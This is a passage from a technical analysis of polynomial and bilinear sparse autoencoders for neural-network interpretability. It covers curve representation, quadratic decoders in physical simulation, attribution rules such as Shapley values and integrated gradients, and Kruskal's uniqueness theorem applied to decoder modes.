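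The quadratic term gives only a modest gain, because a straight line already fits a gentle bend well. Splitting the curve in the middle and fitting a separate line to each half reduces the error to 0.00019. A linear decoder with two atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reconstructs the parabola exactly if the code contains both t and t². In this example, the quadratic decoder needs one fewer latent, but it does not reach any point that a linear decoder could not.

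#### A circle

No polynomial decoder can trace a circle exactly with one latent. Suppose the output is (p(z), q(z)), where p and q are polynomials, and that it stays on a circle of radius r around the origin. Then p² + q² = r² for every z in some interval, and hence for every z. Let n be the larger of the two degrees, and let p_n and q_n be the coefficients of zⁿ in p and q. The coefficient of z²ⁿ in p² + q² is p_n² + q_n², which is positive because at least one of p_n and q_n is nonzero. If n were 1 or more, p² + q² would grow with z and could not equal a constant. So n is 0, and the output is a single point. The same argument rules out circles centred elsewhere and spheres in any number of dimensions.

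A cubic curve can meet a circle at no more than six points, because p² + q² − r² has degree six. It therefore cannot pass through all seven days of the week placed on a circle, even if there are no other points between them.

Polynomials can still approximate an arc, and how well depends on the encoder as well as the decoder. PolySAE's encoder computes each latent from the activation's position along one direction. On a flat arc, the natural choice is the direction parallel to the chord. The decoder then reproduces the coordinate along the chord exactly and approximates the arc's height as a function of that coordinate. The height is symmetric about the arc's midpoint, so the best fit has no cubic term, and degree 3 does no better than degree 2.

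The cubic term becomes useful if the arc also rises steadily in a third direction, like one coil of a spring. The encoder can then measure the height, which is proportional to the angle. Bhalla and colleagues describe the representations of years in Llama-3.1-8B as such a helix. The table gives the smallest mean squared error for one latent under these two encoders, as a fraction of the squared radius, for points spread evenly over the arc.

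| Part of the circle | Flat arc, straight line | Flat arc, degree 2 or 3 | Rising arc, degree 2 | Rising arc, degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.0077 | 0.000014 | 0.00014 | 0.0000014 |
| Half | 0.095 | 0.0047 | 0.0075 | 0.00031 |
| Whole | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.042 |

On a flat quarter circle, the quadratic term reduces the error by a factor of more than 500, and on a flat half circle by a factor of 20. On a whole flat circle it does not help, and neither would a polynomial of degree 100. Along any single direction, two different points have the same value. For example, if the encoder measures height, the leftmost and rightmost points have the same value. The decoder must return the same output for both, and the best output is halfway between them. To represent a whole circle in a plane, PolySAE needs several latents, as an ordinary SAE does.

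### Quadratic decoders in physical simulation

Engineers use quadratic decoders to speed up simulations of fluids and structures. A simulation may store the state of a fluid as thousands or millions of numbers, one or more for each point of a grid. Engineers compress the state into a few coordinates, simulate how those coordinates change, and decode the result. The usual decoder is linear and does badly on a narrow pulse that travels across the grid, because the pulse occupies different grid points at each moment and so moves into new dimensions.

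Geelen, Wright and Willcox (2022), in *Operator inference for non-intrusive model reduction with quadratic manifolds*, add all pairwise products of the coordinates to the decoder:

1. They find the r directions of greatest variance by singular value decomposition, and use the positions along them as the code.
2. They compute what the linear decoder misses.
3. They fit the missing part to the products of the coordinates by least squares, usually with a penalty on large coefficients.

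The closed curve (cos t, sin t, ½ cos 2t), sampled at 100 points and compressed to two coordinates, illustrates the method. The relative error is 0.4032 with a linear decoder and 0.0258 with a quadratic one. Both squared coordinates are needed, since the better one alone only reduces the error to 0.3042. The product of the two coordinates contributes nothing.

A quadratic decoder would be exact here if the code were (cos t, sin t), because the third coordinate, ½ cos 2t, equals cos² t − ½. But the direction of greatest variance is tilted and mixes the first and third coordinates, so the code differs slightly from (cos t, sin t), which causes the remaining error. Geelen and colleagues point out that fitting the code and both parts of the decoder together would be more accurate, but it is a difficult optimization problem.

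The larger test was a pulse moving at constant speed across a grid of 4,096 points. With 29 coordinates, the linear decoder captured 80.9% of the squared variation in the data and the quadratic one 98.1%. With 15 coordinates, the figures were 50.5% and 80.5%. A model using the quadratic decoder with 30 coordinates predicted the pulse's motion about as accurately as one using the linear decoder with 60.

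In *Quadratic Approximation Manifold for Mitigating the Kolmogorov Barrier*, Barnett and Farhat (2022) report a larger reduction in the number of coordinates for the turbulent wake behind a simplified car body. Their quadratic model needed roughly the square root of the number that an equally accurate linear model needed, and it ran more than 32 times faster. This reduction is close to the best one can expect, because n coordinates have only n(n + 1)/2 products. A quadratic decoder can therefore use about n²/2 directions. The moving pulse fell far short of that limit, as a square-root reduction from 60 coordinates would have left about 8.

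These results show that quadratic terms can help when the data curve through many dimensions. However, the setting is more favourable than a language model's activations, because the data come from one physical process, the code has only a few dozen coordinates, and each product of two coordinates can have its own vector. With 29 coordinates, this requires 435 vectors, whereas PolySAE shares 64 vectors among about 134 million pairs.

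Reconstruction error is also an incomplete measure of success in this field. *Operator Inference Aware Quadratic Manifolds with Isotropic Reduced Coordinates* (2025) describes a method that selects the decoder partly by how well the compressed model predicts the system's future. On transport and turbulent flow problems, the resulting models were up to nearly 100 times more accurate than models whose decoder was fitted to reconstruction error alone.

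### What a quadratic form can describe

A latent of a bilinear autoencoder has the value xᵀWx. The points where this value equals some constant form a curve or surface, called a level set, and the eigenvalues of W determine its shape. In two dimensions there are three main cases:

- **One nonzero eigenvalue.** The form x₁² equals 4 on the two parallel lines x₁ = 2 and x₁ = −2. The region between them is a slab.
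- **Two eigenvalues of the same sign.** The form x₁² + 4x₂² equals 4 on an ellipse that reaches 2 units along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. A larger eigenvalue makes the ellipse narrower in that direction.
- **Two eigenvalues of opposite sign.** The form x₁² − x₂² equals 4 on a hyperbola, which has two branches opening to the left and right.

With three or more nonzero eigenvalues, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid and the hyperbola a hyperboloid. Moving along a direction with an eigenvalue of zero does not change the form's value. For an activation with 1,024 entries, a form of rank two has 1,022 such directions, so its ellipse is the cross-section of an unbounded cylinder.

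Dooms and colleagues interpret these shapes as detectors. They say the sum (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)² detects directions w₁ and w₂ together, and the difference detects w₁ without w₂. Their description of the difference is apt, but the sum can be large when only one direction is present. If the directions are the coordinate axes, the sum is 9 at (3, 0), where the second direction is absent, and only 8 at (2, 2), where both are present. The product x₁x₂ is a better detector of two things together, since it is 0 at the first point and 4 at the second. The product's eigenvalues have opposite signs, so its level sets are hyperbolas.

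#### The circle again

The form x₁² + x₂² equals r² everywhere on a circle of radius r centred at the origin. It is useful for finding the circle because the two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the circle's plane, and the value of the latent gives the radius. Because this value is constant, it does not identify a position on the circle. If weekdays lay on such a circle, the latent could indicate that a token was a weekday but not which one.

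Dooms and colleagues argue that one latent of rank two can capture a circle, where a linear SAE needs two atoms. A researcher can read the circle's plane from the latent's weights, but the latent alone cannot reconstruct the points on the circle. For a unit circle, its best reconstruction of X is the same at every point: the matrix with ½ in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. The squared error is always ½, which is half the squared size of X. Two more latents in the same plane, x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, supply the missing half. At angle θ they equal cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The reconstruction can be exact with all three latents, but that is no fewer than an SAE needs.

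Even three latents determine the position only up to a half turn, because doubling θ and θ + 180° gives the same direction. A half turn flips the activation's sign, which leaves every product of two of its entries unchanged. If twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, January and July are opposite each other and would have identical codes. Seven evenly spaced weekdays don't have this problem, because the point opposite Monday lies between Thursday and Friday.

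The loss of sign matters less when the circle is away from the origin. The equation (x₁ − a)² + (x₂ − b)² = r² contains linear terms in x₁ and x₂, which a quadratic form lacks. But if a third coordinate x₀ equals 1 on every token, the form (x₁ − ax₀)² + (x₂ − bx₀)² equals r² everywhere on the circle. This form is still a sum of two squares, so its rank is two. One of its two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues still lies in the circle's plane, but the other is tilted towards x₀. The product x₀x₁ equals x₁, including its sign, so other latents can recover the position completely. Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle of this kind, in which activations were arranged by the first digits of a year.

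A single quadratic equation cannot describe every curve exactly. The helix (cos t, sin t, t) satisfies x₁² + x₂² = 1, but so does every other point on the cylinder it winds around. Separating a curve from its surroundings takes several equations, and the height of a helix is not a polynomial function of the other two coordinates.

### What linear decoders already do with curves

A curved decoder has to be compared with groups of straight atoms. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a curve or surface if a fixed set of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. The set may contain no more atoms than the dimension of the flat space around the shape, which is two for a circle, three for a sphere or a helix, and four for their version of a torus.

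They prove that capture follows under favourable conditions, including that the dictionary contains atoms that span the right space and that no two atoms are too similar. For a shape in a space of k dimensions, the cosine of the angle between any two atoms must be smaller than 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. The proof assumes an idealized search for the best code instead of a trained encoder, and that search can use negative coefficients, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce. With nonnegative coefficients alone, two atoms can reach only a wedge of the plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three.

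The alternative to capture is tiling, where different atoms represent different parts of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, each region has its own atom, and the atoms rarely fire together. In dilution, several atoms fire in each region, the groups for neighbouring regions overlap, and there are far more atoms in total than the shape requires. Both can reconstruct the shape accurately, but dilution makes the shape hard to recognize because no atom or small group corresponds to all of it.

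#### Forty-eight known shapes

To see when capture occurs, they built artificial activations from shapes that they knew in advance. They used eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) in six variants each. The experiment went as follows:

1. They rescaled the 48 shapes to the same average size and placed each at a random orientation in a space of 128 dimensions.
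2. They made each artificial activation by choosing a few shapes at random, picking a random point on each, and adding the points together with a little noise.
3. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms on two million such activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents.
4. For each shape, they picked the few atoms that best matched it, deleted the rest of the code, and measured how much of the shape's true contribution the remaining atoms reconstructed.

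Capture was best with about four active latents. It declined with fewer, as unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with many more, as redundant atoms fired for each point and the SAE moved into dilution.

The location of this peak is surprising because each test activation combined four shapes, which together occupy 10.5 dimensions on average. An SAE with four active latents therefore cannot give every shape all the atoms that capture requires. In the same experiment, the groups of atoms that fire together matched the true shapes most cleanly at 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the 10.5 dimensions better. The experiment still supports the broader point that the sparsity setting affects whether an SAE keeps a shape together.

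#### Shapes in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the test with the best few atoms. These SAEs were in the dilution regime. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of atoms that each shape should need. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A researcher who inspected only one of these latents would be unlikely to guess that the years lie on a curve.

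Grouping latents after training can recover the shape. Bhalla and colleagues did this by fitting an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of units is coupled after accounting for the influence of all the others. Latents that tile the same shape have strong couplings, which can be negative if the latents exclude one another. This method recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Similarity between atoms, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, did not separate the groups, but this comparison covered only three latents for each of three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping after training as a workaround, because latents that help represent several shapes make the statistics less clear.

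Bilinear autoencoders could help with this problem. A composite latent stores several directions together in its weights, so training groups them. This helps find the subspace, but to see where a token lies within it, a researcher still has to project the activation linearly onto the eigenvectors.

#### Steering along straight segments

Bhalla and colleagues also changed activations in Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the model uses these curves. For temperature, they used the prompt "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", where f is a number, followed by ", which is". They divided the temperatures into 5 to 10 ranges and computed the average activation, or centroid, for each. Then they moved the activation in small steps along straight lines from one centroid to the next and recorded the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot". The probabilities changed smoothly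 and in the expected order. Tests on ages, years, colours and days gave similar results.

This is evidence that order along the curve influences the model's output, but it does not show that an intervention has to follow the curve exactly, because the path consisted of a handful of straight segments. Even on a circle, ten equal segments stay within 5% of the radius from the curve. A linear decoder can produce such a path by changing which atoms it uses. To improve on that, a polynomial decoder would have to be more accurate, use fewer latents, or make the curve easier for a person to recognize.

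### Two arguments for quadratic atoms

Dooms and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for building a dictionary from quadratic forms: quadratic latents are naturally sparse, and activations might be sparse sums in product space.

#### The receptive field gap

The receptive field of a latent is the set of activations for which its response exceeds some threshold τ. For an SAE latent with direction w, it is the half-space where w · x > τ. For an atomic latent, it is the region where (w · x)² > τ, which consists of the two half-spaces on either side of a slab, though Dooms and colleagues call the region itself a slab.

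Their theorem compares the sizes of the two regions. Let w have length one, and let x be a random point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. For any fixed τ between 0 and 1, they state that

P((w · x)² > τ) / P(w · x > τ) = Θ(e^(−dτ(1−τ)/2))

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". For τ = ½ and d = 1,024, they give a ratio of about 10⁻⁵⁶. They conclude that quadratic atoms are exponentially more selective than linear ones as the dimension grows.

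The gap comes from using the same threshold τ for a number and its square. At τ = ½, the linear latent responds when w · x > 0.5, while the quadratic latent's condition, (w · x)² > ½, requires w · x to be above 0.707 or below −0.707. A fair comparison would require the same alignment with w from both latents, so the threshold for the square should be τ². The quadratic latent then responds when w · x is above τ or below −τ. These two cases are equally likely, so it responds exactly twice as often as the linear latent in every dimension.

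The theorem has two further problems. Its proof approximates the distribution of w · x with a bell curve, which is accurate near the centre but not this far into the tail. An exact calculation gives a ratio of about 10⁻⁹⁰ for the same example. Both events are also practically impossible under the theorem's assumptions. In 1,024 dimensions, the typical size of w · x is 1/32, so even the linear threshold of 0.5 is 16 times that size.

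Squaring does have the milder effect of exaggerating differences. Suppose a linear latent has the values (4, 1, 1, 1) on four tokens. Its Hoyer density, the measure of sparsity that bilinear autoencoders use in training, is 0.61. Squaring the values gives (16, 1, 1, 1), which has a density of 0.18. The squared latent looks much sparser, although it ranks the tokens in the same order.

#### Three hypotheses about activations

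Dooms and colleagues propose three counterparts of the linear representation hypothesis in product space:

- **Quadratic:** x xᵀ = Σ z_i W_i, where few latents are active and each W_i is a symmetric matrix.
- **Atomic:** the same, but each W_i has the form w_i w_iᵀ for a single direction w_i.
- **Composite:** each W_i is a fixed, sparse mixture of such matrices, built from directions that all the latents share.

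The atomic hypothesis can hold exactly only in the trivial case where every active direction w_i points along x. The matrix x xᵀ has rank one, so if the active directions are linearly independent, only one latent can be active. Linearly dependent directions must also point along x, because an atomic latent z_i = (w_i · x)² is never negative. For any vector v perpendicular to x, vᵀ(x xᵀ)v is 0, so Σ z_i (w_i · v)² must also be 0. No term in this sum is negative, so each term is 0, and every active w_i must be perpendicular to every such v, which means it points along x.

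For a concrete case, let two features with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ both be active with value 1, so x = w₁ + w₂. Multiplying out gives

x xᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + (w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ)

The two atoms account for the first two terms. The leftover cross term in brackets makes up half of the squared size of the matrix. This leftover share grows with the number of active features. With m perpendicular features of equal strength, their own atoms account for only 1/m of the squared size, which is about 3% for 32 features. So an activation that is a sum of many features, as in the linear hypothesis, fits the atomic hypothesis badly.

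The composite hypothesis has the same difficulty if the shared directions are independent, because the contributions to all but one of them would have to cancel. The general quadratic hypothesis avoids this difficulty. On the unit circle, for example, the three latents described earlier have matrices of rank two, and their weighted sum is exactly x xᵀ. But the latents' values must be coordinated, since cos² 2θ + sin² 2θ is always 1. If they varied independently, the sum would usually not be the product matrix of any activation.

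Dooms and colleagues write that they adopt the hypotheses "not as empirical claims but as the operationalising assumptions" that dictionary learning requires. On this view, the hypotheses specify what kind of dictionary to fit, and training then shows how well it fits. This defence is reasonable because an SAE does not reconstruct activations exactly either, and an approximation can be useful even if the hypotheses behind it are false. It also matters that a trained atomic latent multiplies two different readings of the activation, so it can be negative and its matrix can represent a cross term.

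Even with this defence, the cross terms still require extra latents. Representing each one separately would take a latent for every pair of features that occur together. Alternatively, the dictionary could give a common pair a single atom in the direction w₁ + w₂. When both features are equally strong, this atom reconstructs x xᵀ exactly. But it would be a dedicated latent for a combination such as "Starbucks", and PolySAE's interaction terms are meant to make such latents unnecessary.

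## Mathematical analysis: dividing a polynomial decoder's output among latents

If PolySAE has no latent for "Starbucks" and combines "star" with "coffee" instead, part of the reconstruction comes from the two latents jointly. The decoder's weights determine the exact size of that joint part, but the researcher has to choose a rule for dividing the credit for it between the two latents.

### Counting the terms

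For a given code, the decoder's output is a finite sum. With 64 active latents, the sum contains 64 linear terms and one term for each of the 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples of different latents counted earlier. The decoder also multiplies latents by themselves, which adds 64 squares, 64 cubes and 4,032 terms of the form z_i² z_j. The total is 47,904 terms plus the bias.

Each term consists of a product of latent values and a fixed vector. The vector for two different latents is 2λ₂B_ij. For three different latents it is 6λ₃Γ_ijk, where

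Γ_ijk = Σ U_ir U_jr U_kr C₃,r (summed over r from 1 to 64)

and the factor 6 counts the orders in which the three latents appear in z ⊗ z ⊗ z. A researcher can compute any of these vectors from the weights alone. For a given code, the terms add up to x̂ with nothing left over.

Dividing the output among latents is harder than dividing it among terms, because a term can contain several latents. The 47,904 terms can be grouped by which latents they contain, giving 43,744 groups, one for each latent, pair and triple. Each latent belongs to 2,017 of these groups (its own, 63 pairs and 1,953 triples), whereas in an SAE it would belong to only one.

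### Rules for sharing a product

Let f = z₁ + z₂ + 0.5 z₁z₂ be a readout of the decoder's output, and let the code be (2, 3). The three terms are 2, 3 and 3, so f = 8. Removing latent 1 leaves 3, a loss of 5. Removing only latent 2 leaves 2, a loss of 6. The losses sum to 11 rather than 8 because both include the interaction term. Each loss correctly predicts the effect of switching off that latent, but the two losses are not shares of the total.

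Another common rule, gradient × input, multiplies each latent's value by the partial derivative of f with respect to that latent. Here it also gives 5 and 6, because f is linear in each latent when the other is fixed. It overshoots further with higher powers; for f = z₁², it gives 2z₁², twice the total.

Two other rules always divide the total exactly. Both compare the actual code with a baseline, usually a code of zeros.

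- **Shapley values**, from game theory, add the latents one at a time and average each latent's effect over all possible orders. Latent 1 adds 2 if it comes first and 8 − 3 = 5 if it comes second, so its value is 3.5. Latent 2 adds 3 or 6, so its value is 4.5.
- **Integrated gradients** raise all latents from the baseline together, in proportion, and add up each latent's effect along the way. Latent i receives z_i times the average slope ∂f/∂z_i over that path. For latent 1 this is 2 × (1 + 0.75) = 3.5, and for latent 2 it is 3 × (1 + 0.5) = 4.5.

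The two rules agree for every decoder of degree two or less. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that they coincide for multilinear functions, in which no variable appears squared or to a higher power, and for sums of functions of one variable each. Every quadratic decoder is a sum of these two kinds, since its linear terms and products of different latents are multilinear, and each squared term depends on only one latent.

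Shapley values and integrated gradients first disagree on z₁²z₂, which equals 12 at (2, 3). Shapley values give each latent 6, because the term is zero when either latent is zero. Integrated gradients give 8 to latent 1 and 4 to latent 2. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that, in general, integrated gradients split a product in proportion to the exponents.

| Rule | z₁ + z₂ + 0.5 z₁z₂ = 8 | z₁²z₂ = 12 |
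|---|---|---|
| Removal | 5 and 6 (sum 11) | 12 and 12 (sum 24) |
| Gradient × input | 5 and 6 (sum 11) | 24 and 12 (sum 36) |
| Shapley values | 3.5 and 4.5 | 6 and 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 and 4.5 | 8 and 4 |

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) analyzes a similar function, x₁ + x₁x₂². Gradient × input counts the interaction term three times, once toward x₁ and twice toward x₂, while integrated gradients assign one third of it to x₁ and two thirds to x₂.

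Some writers prefer to split a product by exponents. *Distributing Synergy Functions* gives the example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), which equals 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values credit each variable with half of this, while integrated gradients credit x₁ with 100/101 of it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls the equal split "naive". It also proves that, within the class of methods it considers, only integrated gradients split products by exponent and satisfy a continuity condition on Taylor approximations. But the theorem assumes the split by exponent, so it cannot justify that split. An argument for the equal split is that setting either variable to zero makes the whole product zero, whatever that variable's exponent.

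The choice of rule matters little for PolySAE. With 64 active latents, the rules give different results only for the 4,032 terms of the form z_i² z_j, where they assign one sixth of each term to different latents. A researcher could apply both rules and check whether any conclusion depends on the choice.

The baseline can matter more. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) defines both rules for an arbitrary baseline, whose values stand in for absent variables. If the baseline for f = z₁ + z₂ + 0.5 z₁z₂ is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the amount to divide is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5. The latents receive 2 and 3.5, and the part due to their interaction shrinks from 3 to 1, even though the coefficient 0.5 is unchanged. Zero is the natural baseline for a sparse code because it means that a latent is off.

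### Attribution through shared modes

Calculating exact Shapley values for a general function of 64 latents requires its value on all 2⁶⁴ combinations of present and absent latents, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. PolySAE's low-rank structure reduces the calculation to a few thousand multiplications.

Let v be a readout direction, such as the output weights for one possible next token, and let p_r be the r-th entry of Uᵀz. The quadratic term contributes

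λ₂ Σ (v · C₂,r) p_r² (summed over r from 1 to 64)

to the readout. This is a weighted sum of 64 squares, with no products between different p_r. In other words, the quadratic part is diagonal in the first 64 columns of U. A different readout direction changes the 64 weights v · C₂,r but not the columns. In a general quadratic decoder, each readout direction has its own matrix with its own eigenvectors, and a researcher would have to interpret each set separately. Here every readout uses the same 64 modes, where a mode is one column of U together with its output vectors.

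Latent i contributes U_ir z_i to the sum p_r, and integrated gradients assign it the same fraction of the mode's square and cube as it contributes to p_r. In the earlier toy PolySAE with code (2, 1), the quadratic term added 1 to the first coordinate of the output. Its only mode had the sum p = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so latent 1 receives 60% of the added 1 and latent 2 receives 40%. Expanding the square gives the same answer, 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6 and 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. With the linear term included, latent 1 accounts for 2.6 of the first coordinate's total of 3, and latent 2 for 0.4.

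Shapley values are identical for the squares and need a correction for the cubes. If the latents supply u₁, u₂ and so on to a mode's sum p, integrated gradients give latent i the share u_i p² of p³, and its Shapley value is larger by

½ u_i (Σ u_j² − u_i p)

If two latents contribute 1 and 2, the cube of their sum is 27. Integrated gradients assign them 9 and 18, and Shapley values assign them 10 and 17.

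The modes are harder to interpret. A column of U can have a nonzero weight for each of the 16,384 latents, and nothing in the training objective makes these weights sparse. Modes can also cancel, so a pair of latents may have almost no net interaction because one mode adds a large amount and another subtracts it. Within a mode, a latent's share can be negative. If two latents contribute 3 and −1, the square of the sum is 4, and the shares are 6 and −2. All these numbers are exact, but reporting only the largest could misrepresent the output.

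### Does the decoder determine its modes?

Interpreting individual modes makes sense only if no other set of modes gives the same decoder. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) points out that a matrix of rank above one has a unique decomposition only under strong conditions, such as orthogonal components. Even orthogonality can be insufficient, since the 2 × 2 identity matrix equals u uᵀ + w wᵀ for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors u and w.

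Tensors with three or more indices have less freedom in how they decompose. Joseph Kruskal proved the standard uniqueness result in the 1970s, for use in psychometrics. It uses the k-rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every k vectors from the list are linearly independent. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have k-rank 2, while (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) have k-rank 1 because the first two are parallel.

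A CP decomposition with R terms and three indices uses three lists of R vectors. Kruskal's theorem states that the decomposition is unique if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

where "unique" ignores the order of the terms and the way each term's scale is spread over its vectors. For d indices, as *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) states, the k-ranks must add up to at least 2R + d − 1. The number of terms can even exceed the length of the tensor's sides. For a tensor with three sides of length n, the condition can hold for up to 1.5n − 1 terms.

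The angle-doubling map from the introduction to CP decomposition fails this test. Its three terms have input vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and output vectors (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (0, 1). The input list counts twice because each term contains a square. Each list has k-rank 2, so the sum is 6, but the condition requires 8. The decomposition is in fact not unique, because rotating the input vectors by any angle and the output vectors by twice that angle gives three other terms with the same sum.

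#### Applying the condition to PolySAE

PolySAE's quadratic term easily meets this condition. Two of its three lists are the first 64 columns of U, which have k-rank 64 because they are perpendicular. The condition becomes 64 + 64 + k ≥ 130, so the 64 output vectors in C₂ need a k-rank of only 2. They have this if none is zero and no two are parallel, which is almost certain for 64 trained vectors in 768 dimensions. This requirement is also necessary, since *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that uniqueness fails whenever one of the lists has a k-rank below 2. If two output vectors were parallel, many other pairs of squares would have the same sum.

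The cubic term has four indices, so its k-ranks must add up to at least 131. The three copies of U contribute 192, so the decomposition is unique as long as no output vector is zero.

The linear term is only a matrix, A = C₁Uᵀ, and orthonormality does not make its factors unique. For any 768 × 768 rotation matrix Q,

(C₁Q)(UQ)ᵀ = C₁QQᵀUᵀ = C₁Uᵀ

and UQ still has orthonormal columns. Only the squares and cubes fix the first 64 columns, so the other 704 remain free to rotate, as described earlier. This leaves 247,456 independent angles undetermined, and a researcher should not interpret any of those 704 columns individually.

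#### Bilinear autoencoders and other decompositions

In the atomic bilinear autoencoder, each latent's matrix has a single product, so it cannot be decomposed further. The composite version mixes 16,384 products into 8,192 latents. Its three lists have k-ranks of at most 8,192, 1,024 and 1,024, so their sum is at most 10,240, while Kruskal's condition requires at least 32,770.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes, so a decomposition that fails it may still be unique. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) reviews weaker conditions for tensors in which one of the lists is linearly independent. These do not apply to the composite version either, since each of its lists has more vectors than dimensions. Interpreting each latent's whole matrix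 W_i is safer, because its eigenvectors do not depend on how training split it into products.

Finding a CP decomposition is much harder than checking one. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, point out that computing a tensor's rank is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and that a best approximation with a fixed number of terms may not exist. The product z₁²z₂ illustrates the second problem. No two cubes add up to it, but two cubes can come as close as one likes:

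z₁²z₂ ≈ ((z₁ + εz₂)³ − z₁³) / 3ε

As ε shrinks, the error approaches zero, but the coefficients of the two cubes grow without limit, reaching about 33 and −33 at ε = 0.01. PolySAE doesn't need to search for a decomposition because it trains the factors directly. A researcher who fitted a CP decomposition to some other trained decoder could end up with large terms that nearly cancel.

Kruskal's theorem also applies to only one trained tensor at a time. A second training run ends with different weights, and so with a different tensor, whose unique modes need not match those of the first. Dooms and colleagues found that bilinear autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties shared most of their overall subspace but far fewer of their individual latents.

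### Where the exactness stops

The exact sum gives x̂ as a function of the code, so it leaves out the reconstruction error and the encoder. PolySAE's encoder still contains ReLU and TopK, and a small change in the activation can replace one latent with another. The earlier toy SAE's encoder, for example, keeps only the highest-scoring latent. For the activation (2.1, 1), the three latents score 2.1, 1 and 2.06, so latent 1 is active. For (1.9, 1), they score 1.9, 1 and 1.94, so latent 3 is active instead. An attribution can give latent 1's exact contribution to the first reconstruction, but not how the reconstruction would respond to a change in the activation.

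#### Signs in the bilinear autoencoder

The bilinear autoencoder has no such break because its decoder is linear. Latent i contributes z_i W_i to X̂ regardless of the other latents, so there are no products of latents to divide. But this result applies only to quadratic readouts, since X̂ can be used to compute (w · x)² but not the sign of w · x.

As with the off-centre circle, a constant coordinate restores the sign. If x₀ = 1 on every token, the matrix X gains a row that is the activation itself. The corresponding row of X̂ is a reconstruction of x, and each latent contributes z_i times the matching row of W_i. The reconstruction is therefore a sum of one term per latent, as in an SAE, but the latents are quadratic.

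However, training may give little weight to that row. For an activation of length 30, the new row and the matching column account for only about 0.2% of the squared size of X, not counting the constant's own square. A larger constant would raise this share, to a maximum of half when the constant equals the activation's length.

#### Later layers

The rest of the network is rarely polynomial. Normalisation, for example, divides the activation by a measure of its size, which depends on every latent. Suppose latent 1 contributes (3, 0) and latent 2 contributes (0, 4). Their sum, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing by the length gives a first coordinate of 3/5 = 0.6. Without latent 2 it would be 1, although latent 2 contributes nothing to that coordinate before normalisation. Researchers often hold the divisor at its measured value, which makes the attributions sum to the total but ignores each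 latent's effect on the divisor.

Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is not polynomial either. It is easy to work around at the network's output, because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. This workaround fails inside attention layers, which use softmax to set how much each token draws on the others. Ordinary MLP layers apply functions such as ReLU, which have the same on-off patterns as a neural-network decoder.

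In a network built entirely from quadratic layers, every activation would still be a polynomial in the code, but the degree would double with each layer. PolySAE's output has degree 3 in the code, so one quadratic layer raises it to 6 and two raise it to 12. With 64 active latents, there are about 131 million possible terms of degree 6 or less and about 31 trillion of degree 12 or less. The network could still compute their sum quickly, but there would be too many terms for a person to read.

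*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) built small image classifiers of this kind. With L quadratic layers, the output contains only terms of degree 2ᴸ. Appending a constant 1 to the input adds terms of lower degree. On photographs of house numbers, a four-layer version reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for a similar ReLU network.

In a three-layer version, products with the constant accounted for about 90% of the magnitude of the interactions in the first two layers. Such products are linear in the other factor, so the network was much simpler than one would expect from its nominal degree of 8. If language models could also work this way, exact analysis might extend through several layers. However, the result comes from a small classifier, and existing language models use other kinds of layers.

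### Measuring interactions in the network instead

The alternative is to keep the decoder linear and look for interactions in how the network processes the sum. Researchers can compute some of these interactions from weights and latent values. For example, the latents of a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once, may interact when a neuron combines them. If two latents contribute a and b to the input of a ReLU neuron without a bias, their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects when a and b have the same sign. When the signs differ, the joint effect is less than that sum by the smaller of |a| and |b|. Contributions of 5 and −2 give separate outputs of 5 and 0 but a joint output of 3, a gap of 2. Averaging these gaps over many tokens gives each pair of latents an interaction score, which can help researchers choose which pairs to study more closely.

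Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure interactions in the model's behaviour:

1. For each prompt, they take the 16 SAE latents with the largest values.
2. They remove random subsets of these latents' contributions from the activation and leave everything else in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error.
3. They run the rest of the model and record a score for one behaviour, such as subject–verb agreement.
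4. They fit an additive formula with 17 coefficients, and a pairwise one with 137, to the results for 256 subsets.
5. They test both formulas on another 128 subsets.

Their main measure is the share of variation across subsets that the best additive formula leaves unexplained. It is zero if the rest of the model is affine (linear plus a constant) over the activations tested.

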